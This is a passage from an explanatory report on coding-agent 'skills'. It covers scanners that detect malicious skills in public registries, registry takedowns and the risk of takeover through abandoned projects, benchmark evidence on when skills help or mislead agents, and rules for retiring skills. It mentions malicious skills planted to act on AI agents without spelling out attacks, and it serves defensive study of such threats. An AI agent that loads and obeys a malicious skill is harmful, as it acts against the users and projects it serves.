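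The most accurate scanner, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that gives a coding agent written guidance for reviewing other skills. With Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4 and the same guidance, it caught slightly more but wrongly blocked 30.8%, so maintainers can't assume that guidance tested with one model will work equally well with another. After the researchers studied the guidance's mistakes and revised it, it did better in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 22.7 percentage points on a combined measure of precision and recall.

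How common attacks are determines whether a 6.3% false-alarm rate is acceptable. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 are malicious, about the rate in the January sample. The best scanner would catch 149 of them and wrongly flag about 6,290 harmless skills, so only one warning in 43 would be correct. If 20% of the skills were malicious, as Cisco reported for ClawHub, nearly four in five warnings would be correct. Scanning is very useful during a mass attack, but it could easily cause alert fatigue when attacks are rare.

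Skills that pass automated scans may still need human review. Xiong and Zhang had two reviewers examine 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the results of the registry's three scanners. They estimated that about 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged contained something a person should check. The reviewers looked for any concern worth checking, so this does not mean that 24% were malicious.

### Removal, signing and review before listing

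The registries took down all 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. But users who had already copied one would still have it unless someone warned them.

A digital signature lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the publisher is honest or competent. None of these studies measured the effect of signing on skill registries, but Holzbauer and colleagues found a weakness that better control over publishers' identities could reduce. On Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, 121 listed skills depended on seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over. The researchers reserved the names to prevent this and told the registries. They recommended that registries store their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does, so that a listing does not depend on the author's account.

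Having a person review every skill before listing it would be expensive but possible. ClawHub grew by about 350 skills a day in spring 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would have taken about 58 hours a day, or seven people working eight-hour days without a day off. A company could pay for that, but volunteers could hardly keep it up. The estimate also leaves out new versions of existing skills, and ten minutes would be too short to judge whether specialist advice was correct. Human review is much more realistic for a small library such as K-Dense's, which has 163 skills.

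Security also conflicts with upkeep. Installing every new version automatically brings corrections promptly, along with anything harmful that a later publisher adds, while keeping a fixed copy avoids later attacks but misses the corrections. Gao and colleagues recommend that users set up alerts for changes to the original. Software could also propose each change as an edit to the project's own copy, for a maintainer to approve. The maintainer could then rerun the project's stored cases before the new wording reached the AI reviewer.

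## Controlled tests of whether skills help, and when to retire them

A skill can be safe and up to date and still make no difference to the agent that loads it. Researchers test this by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the skill. Four large studies from 2026 did this, and their results range from a large average gain to hundreds of documented failures and slowdowns. In each study, the model worked inside a harness, which is software such as Claude Code or Codex that gives the model tools, files and skills.

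### Four sets of experiments

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. All but six would take a specialist at least an hour. Each task came with skills that explained how to handle that kind of problem without giving the answer. Agents attempted each task three times with the skills and three times without, and a program checked whether each result was correct.

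*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from the skills instead. The researchers matched each of 98 public skills for software work to a real project. A model then read each skill and wrote ten programming tasks that should call for it, along with tests. The researchers loaded the skill explicitly, so the model being tested received it even if its description was vague.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues reran the SkillsBench tasks to see whether the same skills help every model in every harness (*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, 2026). Dong, Gao and colleagues looked for cases where skills do harm (*Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, 2026). When a run with a skill failed, they checked whether the same agent had succeeded at the same task without a skill or with a similar skill. If it had, they compared the records of the two runs to see what the skill had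 changed.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 87 specialist tasks | 15, in 18 combinations with harnesses | No skills against skills supplied with the task | Pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5% |
| Han and colleagues | 980 programming tasks | GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi-K2.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | No skill against one public skill | Share of tests passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9% |
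| Cheng and colleagues | The 87 SkillsBench tasks | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B, each in three harnesses | No skills against skills supplied with the task | Pass rate rose by 4.6 to 19.5 points |
| Dong and colleagues | Tasks from both benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | A bad run with a skill against a better run | 125 failures and 182 cases of much higher cost |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the difference between a gain of 16.6 points and one of 0.3. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their average covers only tasks where a skill matters. Han and colleagues took public skills as they found them, many of them about widely used software that models can already use. The agents passed more than three-quarters of the tests unaided. This left less room for improvement, but 35 of the skills with no clear effect had unaided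 scores below 80%, and for 20 of those the score changed by less than two points. The field also matters, since the gain in SkillsBench was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering.

Of the 98 skills Han and colleagues tested, six had statistically significant effects, four helpful and two harmful. They ran each task only once with the skill and once without, so they could have missed small effects among the other 92. Chance alone could produce about five significant results among that many skills. Two of the six are convincing because the effect was at least 10 points in the same direction in all four combinations of model and harness. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised scores by 17.7 points, and one on a style of Python programming lowered them by 17.0.

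All 40 runs with the Viper skill used that library, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. The tests may have favoured the skill's approach because a model wrote the tasks from the skill.

The same skill can help one agent and hurt another, as Cheng and colleagues saw on 32 of the 87 tasks. With only three runs per condition, some of those reversals must be luck, but Han and colleagues describe a case with a clear cause. A skill for the testing tool Vitest raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in Codex by 41 points, because without it the agent installed the testing tools on only four of ten tasks. The other three combinations already installed them on nine or ten, so the skill had little to add and gave them no consistent benefit.

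### Skills that models wrote

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before attempting each task. All three did worse than with no skills, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, or writing them took effort it needed for the task. In other cases the agent confidently wrote skills that were wrong. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the average loss was only 1.3 points, according to *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026). The two figures don't show a trend, because the tasks have changed, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out.

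An article republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly reports one engineer's objection that this test merely asks a model to think harder before it starts. Practitioners usually extract a skill from work that has already succeeded.

Two other studies suggest that the objection has some merit. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes skills while it works, tests them and records how each one performs. On 75 SkillsBench tasks, it scored 47.0% with no skills, 53.4% with its own and 59.7% with human-written ones. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2026), models turned records of earlier runs into skills. On one set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59% of the time without a skill, 75% with skills drawn from five successful runs and 52% with skills drawn from five failures. The earlier runs seem to have been attempts at the same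 tasks, which would make success easier than on new tasks.

A model's draft therefore seems useful when it records something that worked. None of these experiments tested the arrangement that Meta and the kernel developers use, in which an expert corrects a model's draft.

### How much of this applies to reviewing

None of the four studies was designed to test AI reviewers. A few SkillsBench tasks resemble reviewing, such as auditing a program's dependencies or detecting intrusions, because the agent has to find problems in existing material. Han and colleagues left out skills they considered subjective, so they probably excluded most review guidance.

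The finding that a skill adds only what the agent lacks should also apply to AI reviewers. It fits OpenAI's reviewer, which found over half of the problems without its rules. The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over, because a programming agent can run its code and discover that the skill misled it, while an AI reviewer often has nothing to run. The benchmarks also check whether the finished work meets the requirements, so they have no direct equivalent of a false positive.

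### Choosing among similar skills

Jiang and colleagues asked agents to pick the useful skills for a task from sets of different sizes. When the set held 100 skills with similar descriptions, about 55% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices and 32% of GPT-5.4's were correct.

In a separate experiment, the agents had the whole set available while they did the task. As the sets grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The success rate hardly changed, going from 36.4% to 39.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that related skills can still be somewhat useful. Another possible explanation is that even the right skill added little. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found a clearer decline. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves whether to load the right skills, and again when similar skills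 from a collection of 34,000 were also available.

A pass rate would not show every effect of skills on an AI reviewer. Each unnecessary skill the reviewer opens adds instructions to look for problems that may not apply, which probably leads to more false positives.

A skill on the right topic may also lack what the task needs. Cheng and colleagues searched public registries for alternatives to the skills supplied with 23 of the tasks. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 36% of these tasks with no skill, 42% with the public skill ranked most relevant, and 49% with the supplied one. For Qwen3.5-27B, the most relevant public skill lowered the pass rate from 17% to 14%. One task involved laboratory results in mixed units. The top-ranked skill could convert units, but it required the original units as input, and identifying them was part of the task.

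When the researchers ranked the candidates by how many of the required steps each one supported, the first choice improved by 4.3 to 5.8 points, or about one more success on 23 tasks. Still, the method takes little work. A maintainer choosing a public skill can list the steps of a typical review and check which ones the skill covers.

### Guidance that conflicts with the project

Skills that had nothing to do with the task caused only two of the 125 failures that Dong and colleagues confirmed. In 86 cases, a skill on the right topic led the agent to do part of the task wrongly or leave it out. Another 24 failures involved files in the wrong place.

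Han and colleagues describe a skill that led a model to put files in the wrong folder. The task asked for four workflow files, which automate a project's routine jobs, in a folder named `ci/`. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 tests. The skill contained a template for almost the same kind of file, and the template's first line placed it in `.github/workflows/`. With the skill, the model copied that location and failed 14 of the 16 tests because the files were not in `ci/`.

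An AI reviewer using the same skill could make the reverse mistake and tell a contributor to move correctly placed files. The skill would still be accurate, since most projects keep such files in `.github/workflows/`, but the model would be treating an example as a requirement.

Examples can also narrow what an agent does. In a case from Dong and colleagues, a task required several settings to be adjustable, including the choice of model. The skill's example covered three other settings, and the agent made only those three adjustable. Similarly, a review skill that illustrates a security check with three kinds of flaw could lead the reviewer to look for only those three.

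Dong and colleagues advise authors to separate requirements from examples and defaults. For review guidance, an author could add that the project's own rules take priority over anything in the skill. Neither measure has been evaluated in a controlled test yet.

### Too many instructions at once

In SkillsBench, scores rose 18.0 points on tasks that came with one skill, 19.0 on those with two or three, and only 10.1 on those with four or more. Length mattered even more, with skills of standard length adding 21.5 points and the most comprehensive documentation adding 0.7. These averages include recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the problem is not limited to older models with small context windows. Labs have since released stronger models, and tasks that need many skills may be harder to help with anyway.

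Cheng and colleagues avoided that second difficulty by keeping the skills the same and changing only how they introduced them. On 41 tasks with at least three skills, agents did better with a plan that gave a goal for each stage, or one that showed which results each step depended on, than with just a list of the skills in order. On tasks with five or six skills, the plan that showed dependencies scored 3 to 12 points higher than the one with stage goals. Some of the harm therefore comes from leaving the agent to work out how the instructions fit together.

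An agent may also follow a procedure that is too demanding for it. One SkillsBench task asks for an exam timetable and allows any method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex solved it on all three attempts without skills. The skills for this task favour integer programming, an exact but demanding technique, and with them the agent ran out of time on all three attempts. GPT-5.5 passed every time with the same skills. In one run its solver stopped early, so GPT-5.5 switched to a simpler method and kept the best timetable it had.

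Most of the extra time and token use that Dong and colleagues recorded came from unnecessary work. In 67 of the 182 cases where a skill more than doubled the time or tokens used, the agent repeated tests and checks after it had finished the main job. A long review checklist could add the same kind of unnecessary work to every change a project receives.

### Do better models make skills unnecessary?

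The tests so far do not show that skills help weak models more than strong ones. Yegge told O'Reilly that skills are a bet against the bitter lesson, and if so, weak models should gain more. But GPT-5.5 gained more from skills than the weaker Qwen3.5-27B in all three harnesses that Cheng and colleagues used. In SkillsBench, the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained 4.1 points, while GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 in the same harness. A model has to be fairly capable to carry out an expert's procedure.

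A little evidence, however, suggests that skills help less as models improve. In that harness, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 points, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, gained 11.1. One pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend, but a model that could do every task unaided would gain nothing from skills, and models are improving quickly.

Whether that matters depends on what the skill contains. Red Hat's *Building skills for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes "capability" skills from "preference" skills. Capability skills make up for something the model does unreliably, such as fetching logs from a server, and become unnecessary as models improve. Preference skills record how a particular organization works, such as the order in which its engineers investigate a fault. Red Hat expects these to last as long as they match what people actually do.

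OpenAI's rule for Codex contains both general advice and a decision specific to the project. The advice on how to spot a change that could break outside programs will probably become unnecessary as models improve. But even a better model could not deduce from general knowledge that somebody had decided to protect the `rawResponseItem` notifications.

This reply has limits, because published rules can enter a model's training data, although perhaps in an outdated version, and an agent may discover a local fact by searching the project's code and past discussions. The case for written guidance is therefore strongest when it states an agreed policy that the available material does not reveal.

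Jiang and colleagues tested skills that models had written from records of earlier runs, so the skills could hardly contain facts known only to an outside expert. In the runs they classified, skills helped by supplying a procedure 65.7% of the time and by supplying missing knowledge only 4.5% of the time. The low figure for knowledge is therefore weak evidence against the previous point.

### Why a zero gain is ambiguous

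General advice needs a test that shows when it no longer helps. The O'Reilly article recommends running the task with and without the skill, and retiring the skill if the gap in performance has closed. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test is not enough, because the gap is also zero when the model fails both times.

In an earlier version of SWE-Skills-Bench, 39 of 49 skills produced no gain. For 24 of these, the agent passed every task with or without the skill. For the other 15, it got the same imperfect score either way. A maintainer who looked only at the gain would treat the two groups alike.

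Wang and colleagues use two scores:

```
U    = share of checks passed without the skill
A    = share of checks passed with the skill
gain = A − U
```

The checks cover only what a competent engineer could not reliably supply without the skill. Suppose a maintainer has three review skills. For each one, the maintainer plants five problems in a copy of the code and runs the AI reviewer three times with the skill and three times without it, so the maximum score for each set of three runs is 15.

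| Skill | Without (U) | With (A) | Gain | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leaks | 14 of 15 (0.93) | 15 of 15 (1.00) | 0.07 | The model no longer needs the skill |
| Locking rules | 1 of 15 (0.07) | 2 of 15 (0.13) | 0.07 | Neither the model nor the skill can do the job |
| Protected names | 3 of 15 (0.20) | 13 of 15 (0.87) | 0.67 | The skill works |

A rule that retires any skill with a gain below 0.10 would remove both the memory-leak skill and the locking skill. That is reasonable for the memory-leak skill, but removing the locking skill would suggest that the reviewer can handle locking, when it misses almost everything and the skill needs repair. Wang and colleagues instead retire a skill when U is at least 0.8, which would remove only the memory-leak skill.

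A high unaided score could also mean that the test was too easy. Wang and colleagues therefore accept it as grounds for retiring a skill only if at least one other model gains more than 0.1 from the skill on the same checks. If a second model went from 0.40 to 0.80 with the memory-leak skill, the planted leaks would be a fair test of what the skill teaches. If no other model improved, the leaks might be obvious, and the skill would stay. Nearly half of the high unaided scores in the study did not meet this condition.

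### How well the retirement test works

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on skills from a public collection. With their main test model, the rule based on gain removed 57.5% of the skills in the same position as the locking skill. The rule based on unaided performance necessarily removed none, because the same score decided which skills were in that position. A fairer comparison used one task to make the decision and a second to check it. In that comparison, the gain rule wrongly removed 45% of such skills and the unaided-performance rule 14%, although this rests on only 29 decisions.

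The researchers also removed from SkillsBench the skills that each rule selected, then ran the tasks again. They deleted 18 skills under the unaided rule and 31 under the gain rule, and neither deletion detectably changed the average score. Deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. Removing skills by a sensible rule therefore seems fairly safe, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

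For reviewing, the unaided rule has a serious weakness: it can retire a skill that still helps. If a reviewer finds 80% of planted security flaws by itself and all of them with a skill, U is 0.8, so the rule retires the skill and the reviewer goes back to missing one flaw in five. Wang and colleagues tested a stricter rule that retires a skill only if the score with it, A, is at least 0.7 and the gain is below 0.10. This rule removed none of the skills that didn't work but hadn't become unnecessary either, and its verdicts were at least as consistent across tasks as the unaided rule's. It suits review guidance better, as long as the maintainer also counts false positives with and without the skill.

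A verdict applies only to the model tested. Across the study's four models, 37% of skills received conflicting verdicts. A public library should therefore mark a skill as unnecessary for a particular model and keep it available for others. The maintainer can save the test and repeat it when a project changes models.

Testing a skill on different tasks is more reliable than repeating one task. With three runs per skill, using three different tasks gave the wrong verdict for 11.4% of skills, compared with 16.1% for running one task three times. In the example above, the maintainer would learn more from trying five different leaks than from trying one leak five times.

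### Automatic testing, repair and removal

Few volunteers will run such tests by hand for every skill, so researchers have proposed software to do it. *SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most complete designs. It tracks each skill through eight states, from raw experience through draft, verified and released to degraded, deprecated and archived. The software monitors how often a skill fails in use. If performance drops, it drafts a repair, a replacement or a proposal to retire the skill, and other agents review the change. It keeps every version so that a person can inspect or reverse a decision, but by default the whole process runs without human involvement.

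The evidence for SkillWiki is limited. The software turned 99 of 125 documents, scripts and other sources into skills, and the team followed one skill through all eight states. This shows that the parts work together. The team did not test whether the resulting skills help agents, or how well the system works with tens of thousands of them.

It also detects problems more reliably in some skills than in others. The software can record a failure when a script crashes, but if a review skill causes the reviewer to miss a bug, the run looks like a success unless somebody later finds the bug and reports it.

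MUSE-Autoskill has a similar gap. It runs tests on any skill that includes them and revises the skill until it passes, which is probably part of why its own skills were useful. But those tests apply to code. When a skill consists only of written instructions, as most review guidance does, the system relies on weaker signs, such as whether the agent's work ran without errors. The model also writes the tests, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both the skill and its tests.

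SpamAssassin can drop rules automatically because volunteers have already sorted the mail it tests them on. Maintaining review guidance automatically requires a similar set of cases, with answers that don't come from the model that wrote the skill. Red Hat built one for its fault-finding skill from real bugs, including their causes and some misleading clues, so the test also penalizes plausible wrong answers. Red Hat recommends running such a test before every update and blocking any version that does worse. Software can run the test and block updates unattended, but someone who knows the project still has to decide what counts as the right answer and change it when the project's policy changes.
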